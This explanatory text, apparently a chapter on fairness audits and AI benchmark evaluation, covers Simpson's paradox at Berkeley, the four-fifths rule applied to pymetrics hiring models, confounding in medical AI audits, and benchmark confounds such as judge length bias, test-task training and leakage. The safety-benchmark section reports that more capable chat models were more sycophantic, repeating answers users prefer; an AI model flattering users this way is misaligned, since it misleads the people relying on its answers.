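For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the 4,321 women. In *Science* in 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell reported that, of 85 departments, 4 had a significant bias against women and 6 had one against men. Figures from the six largest departments show how these results are consistent with the overall gap.

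| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted almost two thirds of their applicants. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, apply the admission rates for each sex to the same mix of departments and get 39% for men and 43% for women, a 4-point advantage for women instead of the 15-point disadvantage in the unadjusted rates.

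The Berkeley admissions data are a textbook example of Simpson's paradox, but the reversal is only partial because women had lower admission rates than men in departments C and E. Women's adjusted admission rate is 4 points higher than men's, but the two rates are almost identical when department A is excluded.

The adjusted figures suggest that most departments did not favour men over women who applied to the same department, but they do not show that women had an equal chance of a graduate education. Schools may have steered girls away from mathematics, or a department's reputation may have discouraged women from applying. If so, the choice of department is a mediator, and holding it constant leaves part of the disadvantage out of the estimate. The university also influenced the result by deciding how many places each department had.

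Even comparing admission rates within a department can mislead. If only women with outstanding records applied to department A, their 82% admission rate could be lower than they deserved. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the case as a causal question, because correlations alone are an unreliable guide to fairness.

### The four-fifths rule

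American employment guidelines from 1978 contain a simple test for differences in selection rates between groups, known as the "four-fifths rule". An auditor divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the *impact ratio*. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the selection procedure has an *adverse impact* on the group.

Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 200 White applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75. To test for significance, the auditor divides the difference by its standard error:

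z = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 2.46,

where 0.55 is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant, so this position shows adverse impact. With half as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 1.74 and the position would pass.

The four-fifths rule doesn't apply to university admissions, but the Berkeley figures show how pooling can change an audit's result. Across the six departments combined, 30% of women and 45% of men were admitted. The impact ratio for women is therefore 0.67, well below the 0.8 threshold, and a pooled audit would report adverse impact on women. Within departments, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.76 for men in department A, so separate audits would report adverse impact only on men in that department.

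### One vendor's models, 1,746 positions

Pooling can also hide adverse impact, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found for a widely used screening tool. The tool's maker, pymetrics, gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

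Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Employers are likely to reject applicants who aren't recommended without looking at them. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before clients use it.

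| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers reported only pooled figures and found no cause for concern. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of them.

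Because hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, the study uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that on average no more than 5% of the significant results are false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure of 17.6% may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can choose which positions to investigate.

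One remaining source of false alarms is that the test compares each group with whichever group did best at that position. Choosing the comparison group after seeing the rates makes large gaps more likely by chance. But the same problem affects the results for Hispanic applicants, who are almost as numerous in the data as Black applicants, and only 6 positions showed adverse impact on them. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 82 positions that showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

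These 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black people, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the 26% as a share of applicants rather than applications.) If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

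The summary also says that the tools increase racial bias, which the study cannot establish. The study has no data on how the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. It also does not measure how well applicants would have done the job, so it cannot show whether the models' choices were justified. Under American law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but does not by itself make a practice illegal.

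### The missing race data

About 60% of applicants have no race on record. The analysis includes only positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race, so the 10.6% figure is based on 772 positions, fewer than half of the total. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants who did not report their race or affected positions with too little data.

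That is probably right for the number of people and positions affected. The percentage could be too high or too low, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't. Much of the data is probably missing because employers choose whether pymetrics may ask, and gender and country are missing about as often as race. But where applicants had a choice, trust and willingness to take risks may have affected whether they answered, and the games measure both traits.

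### Why averaging hides the gaps

Black applicants have a lower recommendation rate overall, as they do in the 82 positions, so this result is not another Simpson's reversal. The pooled gap is smaller because averaging mixes positions with large gaps and positions with small or opposite ones.

Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, each with 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
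|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60% | 40% | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Warehouse job | 56% | 64% | 0.88 for White applicants |
| Both jobs | 58% | 52% | 0.90 for Black applicants |

Black and White applicants apply to the two jobs in equal proportions, so there is no imbalance like the one that produced the Berkeley figures. The gaps in the two jobs are −20 and +8 points, which average to the raw gap of −6, so adjusting for the job would change nothing. The problem would therefore be no more visible in a regression that controls for the job and reports one coefficient for race than in the pooled figures. An auditor has to report the gap for each job separately to find it.

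### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether the same people are rejected repeatedly when many employers use one vendor. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% (about 20 people) received no recommendations, far more than one would expect if each decision were independent. In a simulation that tested 939 applicants on 495 models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. Applicants would need to try about 25 models to reduce their chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

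Some of this agreement may come from differences in applicants' ability, since even employers who share no software should tend to reject the same people. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found that rejections were close to independent. But Kline's team had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removes the differences in ability that would make employers agree. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the repeated rejection comes from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicant quality affects this finding, though not the one on adverse impact.

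### What the rules require on pooling

The American guidelines apply the test to each job. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a vendor's results across many employers are therefore the wrong figures to test, or at best incomplete. It is less certain who will enforce the test. In Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, President Trump called into question *disparate-impact* liability, the legal principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them. The order does not repeal Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on which the four-fifths rule rests. When Bommasani and colleagues published their study in 2026, the order's consequences for employment policy were still unclear.

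New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited every year and to publish a summary. The city's guidance allows an auditor to use data that a vendor has collected from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the employers' data. Under that method, pymetrics would have reported the reassuring ratio of 0.90. The guidance does not address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position.

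*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Employers have discretion over whether their tools are in scope, so some of the rest may have decided that the law did not cover them. An analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data, opaque methods and unsuitable measures. Some audits reported the make-up of the group that advanced, which reveals little unless readers also know who applied. The law places no duties on vendors, which can cite trade secrets to refuse to take part.

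Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. This would expose gaps like those in the finance job, but positions with few applicants provide little evidence. If 60 of 100 White applicants are recommended and there are only 30 Black applicants, the gap in recommendation rates has to reach about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. Finding no significant gap for such a position is therefore weak evidence of fairness. An auditor could also report the pooled ratio, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the separate ones.

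### When an unadjusted gap misleads

Medical audits more often compare error rates than selection rates. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three collections of chest X-rays. The models misclassified ill patients as healthy more often in historically underserved groups. The study defines bias as a difference in performance between groups, so such a gap counts as bias whatever its cause.

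*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) objects to bias assessments that ignore confounders. A companion letter, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), explains how age and the frequency of disease could produce the gaps. In one of the collections, 7% of X-rays from White women over 40 were labelled "no finding", meaning no sign of disease, compared with 21% of those from Black women under 40.

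Suppose an image contains signs that multiply the odds of being healthy by five, and the model can also identify which of these two groups the patient belongs to. It would estimate a 57% chance that the younger woman is healthy and a 27% chance for the older one. With a threshold of 50%, it classifies only the younger woman as healthy. It will therefore misclassify ill patients as healthy more often if they are young, even though it weighs the signs of disease in the same way for everyone.

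A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, fits this explanation. Its model's rate of wrongly declaring patients healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more of these errors tended to have fewer healthy patients wrongly declared ill. One would expect this pattern if a single threshold suited the groups differently, whereas a model that read one group's images badly would tend to make more errors of both kinds for that group.

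Bernhardt and colleagues accept that wrongly classifying an ill patient as healthy may do the same harm whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Adjusting the thresholds or reweighting the training data can correct for differences in age and disease frequency between groups. If doctors have systematically missed disease in one group, the training labels are wrong, and the best remedy is to label the images again.

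Wrong labels can also reverse the result of an audit. Suppose two groups each contain 100 ill patients, and doctors recorded 20 of those in the second group as healthy. A model that copies the doctors' mistakes will match every label and appear fair. A model that correctly identifies all 200 ill patients will appear to make 20 errors, all in the second group. Adjusting for age would not help, because the recorded outcome is wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same kind of problem in a tool that used cost to measure illness.

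Age was also an issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who had not reoffended within two years, the tool had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of the White ones. ProPublica also found a racial gap in scores after adjusting for age, criminal history and later offending. Rudin, Wang and Coker argued in 2020 that this adjustment relied on wrong assumptions about how the score varies with age. When they modelled that relationship more accurately, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

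Age is a fairly safe variable to hold constant because police practices cannot change it, although a court may still question whether youth should count against anyone. Criminal history is less safe because heavy policing lengthens people's records, as in the earlier example of predicting arrests. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, adjusting for criminal history hides some of the discrimination from the audit.

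Adjustment does not always remove a gap. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested a model that estimates whether spots on lung scans are cancerous. With the threshold set to clear 90% of scans without cancer, it detected 69% of cancers in White participants and 39% in Black participants. The available clinical factors did not explain the difference, and the researchers concluded that it might count as unfair. However, only 28 of the scans with cancer came from Black participants. Splitting so few scans by clinical factors leaves little chance of finding an explanation, so the failure to find one is weak evidence of unfairness.

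### When adjustment hides discrimination

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes the opposite error, *included-variable bias*, which occurs when an auditor holds constant something that should not excuse the difference. In the paper's example, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (US Supreme Court, 1971), the company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees but had little to do with job performance. An audit that compared only employees with the same education would have understated the disparity, even though the diploma requirement caused it.

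The invented firm could have the same problem. Suppose 300 of its 500 majority-group applicants have a referral, as do 100 of its 500 minority-group applicants. As before, the tool recommends 80% of referred applicants and 30% of the others, in both groups. It therefore recommends 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority, an impact ratio of 0.67. Adjusting for referral reduces the 20-point gap to zero. Whether this justifies the gap depends on whether a referral is a good reason to prefer an applicant.

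Jung and colleagues propose *risk-adjusted regression* to answer questions like this. The auditor first uses all available information, including race, to estimate each person's chance of the outcome the decision is supposed to be about. The auditor then compares decisions for people from different groups who have the same estimated chance. A variable therefore justifies a difference in decisions only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. Finally, the auditor checks how sensitive the result is to hidden variables.

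They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk a person they believed was carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

| What the analysis holds constant | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to White people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 |
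| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | About 2 |

Adjusting for everything recorded made the disparity look small because the records included reasons for stops, such as "furtive movements", that were related to race but predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger than the raw figure because an estimated 2.7% of the White people whom officers stopped were armed, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people they stopped.

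The methods in the last two rows of the table test different things. Regression with every control tests whether officers treated people differently because of their race, while risk-adjusted regression tests whether the criteria they used had an unjustified effect. In a simulation where race had no direct influence on frisks, the regression with every control correctly showed almost no racial difference. Risk-adjusted regression still gave odds of 1.6 to 1.7, which was also correct, because the simulated officers relied on reasons that did not match the risk.

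The second method also has weaknesses. Officers find weapons only on people they frisk, so the risk estimates face the selective-labels problem. Jung and colleagues found that the disparities would persist even if a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. A single adjusted figure can also hide differences that vary with risk level. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true among high-risk people.

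Risk adjustment also requires an outcome that is free of bias. Success in a job is harder to define than the presence of a weapon. If the invented firm counts passing the interview as success, referral predicts it strongly, and the 20-point gap will appear justified after risk adjustment. The referral studies found little difference in output per hour, so if the firm uses that measure instead, most of the gap will remain. The auditor's choice of outcome can therefore determine the audit's conclusion.

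### Which assumptions decide the matter

Pfohl and colleagues explain when holding a variable constant should eliminate a gap in a model's performance between groups. They study *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting measures such as accuracy separately for each group. Even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will usually perform differently across groups if the groups differ. How the groups differ determines which variables an auditor should hold constant.

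| How the groups differ | What explains the gap when held constant |
|---|---|
| In their recorded facts only; people with the same facts have the same chance of the outcome | The recorded facts |
| In how common the outcome is; people with the same outcome have similar facts | The outcome |
| In how the facts relate to the outcome | Neither; only the score, and only if the model makes the best possible prediction for each group |

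The first two rows apply to models that do not use group membership as an input. The second row adds a condition to the explanation of the X-ray gaps. Differences in the frequency of disease can make the model miss more illness in one group only if ill patients' images also differ between groups, for example by revealing the patient's age.

Pfohl and colleagues hold a variable constant by reweighting the whole population to match a group on that variable, then comparing the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. In American census data, differences in the recorded facts explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. These differences generally did not explain much of the gap when the model predicted enrolment in public health insurance, and adding each person's group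 to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly all groups. The same adjustment can therefore be reasonable for one outcome and inadequate for another, even with data from the same survey.

An explained gap can still be harmful. When the first row of the table applies, holding the facts constant removes the gap for any model that doesn't use group membership, even a poor one. A poor model may have learned too little about the kinds of people who are common in one group, and the adjusted comparison cannot reveal this. The method also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate and that predicting them well for every group is a fair aim. Berkeley could use it to measure how much of its admissions gap the choice of department accounted for, but not to decide whether to accept that choice as an excuse.

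## Benchmarks: when a model's score reflects something else

Firms often choose an AI model by its benchmark scores, before anyone has tried it on applicants or patients. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. Here the model takes the place of the applicant, and its score is the outcome. The background advantage may be a tendency to write long answers, training on similar questions, or general ability.

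### Judges who prefer long answers

Some benchmarks use a judge instead of an answer key. The judge, either a person or another AI model, compares two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one. Judges tend to prefer answers that are longer and have more headings, bold type and lists. By the omitted-variable formula, the bias from length depends on how strongly length sways the judge and how much longer one model's answers are than the other's.

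Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions. A's answer is longer 800 times and wins 480 of those comparisons (60%). It is shorter 200 times and wins 80 (40%). A wins 56% of the time overall and looks like the better model. To control for length, an evaluator fits the equation

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = quality difference + w × length difference,

where p is A's chance of winning and the length difference is +1 if A's answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The left side is 0.405 when p is 60% and −0.405 when p is 40%, so w is 0.405 and the quality difference is zero. Setting the length difference to zero gives the predicted result at equal length, which is 50%.

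In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues added a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of each instruction. The published score is the average predicted win rate with the length term set to zero. To test the correction, they told the baseline model to be either concise or detailed and compared the results with its usual answers. Length control changed its win rate from 22.9% to 41.9% when it was concise, and from 64.3% to 51.6% when it was detailed.

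The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weak evidence that the correction removed the bias, because the Arena's voters also like long answers. The Arena's researchers showed this in August 2024 by adding length, headings, bold type and lists to their ranking equation. On a common scale, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no other feature's exceeded 0.031. With style held constant, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

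Style control can only adjust for features that someone has measured. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. It ranked second without style control and fifth with it. The public version later ranked about 32nd. The two versions may have differed in substance as well as style, but voters probably also responded to features that the equation left out, such as tone.

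Style control can also remove real differences in quality. If a user asks about a drug's side effects, an answer that lists ten may be both longer and better than one that lists four. Length is then a mediator, because the model's knowledge makes the answer longer and the judge rewards the extra content. The regression treats the whole effect of length as bias and so underrates a thorough model. To separate the bias from the effect of the extra content, researchers would need an experiment that lengthens answers without adding information.

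### Practice on the test task

Length control does not apply to benchmarks with an answer key, but developers have good reason to prepare models for those tests and may have done so to different degrees. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps the top 10% of the text. The method doesn't copy the test questions, and many researchers regard it as legitimate.

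Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice matters. They tested 56 base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using a regression that held the amount of training computation constant, they found that models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models.

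The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved far more from this training, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

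Two further experiments support this explanation. First, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice only to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the newer models' lead, and the gap closed once the originals had practised too. Second, they changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. The standard format scores the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models had almost no lead in it. When the same questions listed lettered options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats.

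Despite the paper's title, its causal diagram treats practice as a mediator, because newer models get more practice and practice raises scores. Whether to hold practice constant therefore depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to use as it is should look at the ordinary score, since a model that has learned to answer multiple-choice questions does answer them better. Someone who wants to know whether developers have found better ways to train models, or which model to adapt to a new task, should compare scores after equal practice.

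The remedy also assumes that all the models have had enough practice that more would make little difference. Practice can teach the subject as well as the format, so an older model may be better at mathematics after 600,000 examples. The adjusted score therefore measures what a model can achieve with training rather than what it could already do.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time on average before practice and 88% after it. A single general factor accounted for 70% of the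 variation in scores before practice and 86% after.

Agreement alone does not show that the rankings are right, because the same practice could have pushed all the models towards one pattern. As evidence against this, Zhang and colleagues found that base models' skill at predicting ordinary text before any practice was closely related to their benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78). A more serious problem is that they excluded six benchmarks where practice produced anomalies, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of models. The remedy was more likely to work on the 24 they kept.

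### Reasoning models and their practice data

Since 2025, many developers have improved models' reasoning by training them further on problems with checkable answers. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, asked how much of the improvement came from familiarity with the test. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other researchers had trained to reason. In the published scores, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points on mathematics benchmarks.

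Wang and Heckel then gave all the models the same two-stage practice. Each model first trained on one problem with a known answer. It then worked on the benchmark's questions without an answer key, and the training rewarded it for giving the answer that most of its attempts had reached. After this practice the lead nearly vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage.

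The 27 points probably overstate how much the practice removed, because the scores before practice came from different papers, whose test conditions may have differed. The practice also resembled the training the reasoning models had already received, so it may have taught the base model to reason rather than just to handle the test. However, the base model was shown only one correct answer. It must already have been able to solve many of the problems, or its majority answers would have been too unreliable to learn from.

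To check whether training on a benchmark's own questions unfairly raises scores, Wang and Heckel repeated the exercise with half of the questions from MATH500, another mathematics benchmark. The models scored almost the same on the half they had not trained on as on the half they had. Wang and Heckel designed the method because scores had depended on the choice of practice data. When they trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several data sets, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16%. An evaluator who can choose the practice data can therefore influence which model scores highest.

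*Leaderboard Incentives*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, treats benchmarking as a game in which developers decide how much to prepare their models for the test. It proves that under current rules there is no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing how much it prepares. Under mild conditions, giving every model the same practice leads to one stable outcome that ranks models by their underlying quality. The proof does not cover how to choose the practice data.

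### Leaked answers and undisclosed training data

A model may also have been trained on the test itself. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of this with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a made-up fact that no model could work out. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, so for every task one copy had been trained on the fact and the other had not. Without the fact, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and rewording the task did not remove the gain.

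This is strong evidence that leaks raise scores, but the figures can't be used to work out how much to subtract from a commercial model's score. The gain depends on how often a model saw the answer and how strongly it learned from seeing it, and Singh set both. The training data in this experiment included each fact dozens of times.

Outsiders do not know what most commercial models were trained on. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, and nobody else can measure it directly. Equal practice would reduce the problem, but some companies do not readily let outsiders train their models, and many benchmarks no longer come with practice data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also left out models with more than 14 billion parameters because of the cost. The evidence for equal practice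 therefore comes from open models much smaller than the strongest ones in use.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Practice affects one test or type of test, while general capability can raise scores on nearly all of them. The effect of capability matters most for benchmarks meant to measure something else. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure safety or just general capability. The title is their term for presenting improved capability as progress on safety.

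Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This sum, which accounted for 71% of the variation, was each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

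| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a judge prefers | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Giving the answer that the text supports | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 0.62 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
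| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to tell apart from capability tests. The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. But the Brier score, which many researchers also use to assess calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers.

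One objection is that capability may make models safer. A model that understands instructions better should cause fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, though it could also do more harm if someone misused it. If capability does improve safety, scores on a good safety benchmark would correlate highly with capability.

Suppose a developer's new model scores 10 points higher on a safety benchmark than its predecessor and is 4 units more capable. Among other companies' models, each additional unit of capability is associated with 2 more points. One would expect 8 of the 10 points from capability alone and attribute the other 2 to the developer's safety work. A hospital that only wants the safer model should still count all 10 points if the benchmark measures a kind of safety it needs. A funder deciding whether to pay for more of the same safety research should consider the 2 points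 attributed to that work.

Even the slope of 2 points per unit may be wrong. Companies that build more capable models may also spend more on safety training. If so, the slope includes the effect of that training, and the adjustment removes that effect from the scores. The correlations cannot show whether this is happening, because they come from finished models in which capability and safety training changed together.

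A strong negative correlation between capability and benchmark score can also hide an improvement. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a new model that is much more capable than its predecessor but equally sycophantic has done better than the trend, even though its raw score is unchanged.

These correlations are based on 26 models, some closely related, such as the two sizes of Llama 3. A rough calculation that treats the models as independent gives a 95% range of 0.31 to 0.81 for Chatbot Arena. For BBQ's ambiguous questions, the range is −0.66 to 0.02, which includes zero. The true uncertainty is larger because related models share data and training methods, so testing another size of the same model adds little information. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for current ones.

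### Averages that hide subgroups

Even a benchmark that measures the right thing can mislead if its average covers very different cases. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports MIT research on models moved to a new setting, such as a second hospital. The MIT team found that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new cases, although researchers have generally assumed that the best models in the first setting stay best in the second.

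For example, in a hypothetical test on 1,000 patients, model A is right for 525 of the 750 patients in one group (70%) and all 250 in the other. Model B is right for 540 of the 750 (72%) and 200 of the 250 (80%). A is more accurate overall, by 77.5% to 74%, but less accurate for the larger group, which makes up three quarters of the patients.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such groups by training thousands of models on data from the first setting and applying them to the second. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches for cases that the most accurate models in the first setting tend to get wrong. The team excluded the cases that models misjudged most, to avoid mistaking difficult cases for misleading patterns. Because the algorithm searches for failures, it will find some that are due to chance, so a group is more convincing if it also makes medical sense. In chest X-rays, models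 with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity and on those with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

Averages can also hide damage from an attempt to make a model fairer. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for bias on nine characteristics, including age, religion and physical appearance. They used BBQ, a test in which half the questions are ambiguous and should always get a neutral answer such as "unknown". Overall accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models, but for physical appearance it rose on one half of the test and fell on the other.

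| Change in accuracy, physical appearance | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 points | +25.1 points | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 points | +20.3 points | +3.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 points | +8.8 points | +3.2 points |

Paraschou and colleagues link this to Simpson's paradox, but a Simpson's reversal would require accuracy to fall on both kinds of question while rising overall. Here, a large gain on one kind outweighs a smaller loss on the other, much as the pymetrics average combined positions with large gaps and those with small ones. The loss still matters, because a screening tool often has too little information to justify a conclusion about someone.

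It is less clear that the models became more prejudiced. The correct answer to a clear question names one of the people in the text. A model that became more likely to name someone would therefore improve on clear questions and do worse on ambiguous ones, even if its wrong guesses followed no stereotype. The study reports accuracy, which treats all wrong guesses equally. To identify prejudice, an evaluator would need to compare how often the wrong guesses matched the stereotype before and after training.

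## What an evaluation report should contain

The 43% higher detection rate in the self-pay mammography programme and pymetrics' pooled impact ratio of 0.90 were both accurate, but they could mislead readers who lacked the other figures needed to interpret them. A good evaluation report includes those figures. Its writers also make most of their choices before seeing the results, since anyone who has seen them can find a reason to prefer whichever comparison looks best.

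### Ten steps, in order

1. Name the question. It may be about prediction, added value or the effect of use, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. A report on the effect of use also has to name what the tool replaces.

2. List the background facts that existed before the tool ran, with their dates. The dates separate a referral, which comes before the score, from a preparation call, which may result from it. The list should also name important facts that nobody recorded, such as family income, so that readers know what the adjustment leaves out.

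3. Draw the assumed causes as arrows, which gives critics something definite to dispute. Anyone who reads the graph that Eisemann and colleagues published for PRAIM can see that their result depends on cancer influencing the choice of viewer only through the normal tag.

4. Check a sample of the background records against the truth. Suppose the firm checks 100 referral records and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and errors at that rate would add 2.9 points to the tool's within-group gap. With 300 clean records, the limits fall to 1% and 1 point.

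5. Report accuracy for the background facts alone, the tool alone and both together, on the same people. Simple comparisons cost little. Sood tested the length of the résumé (AUC 0.467) and a set of keyword rules (0.545) beside the best AI system (0.685). That list still needs a row for background facts such as the job and the referral.

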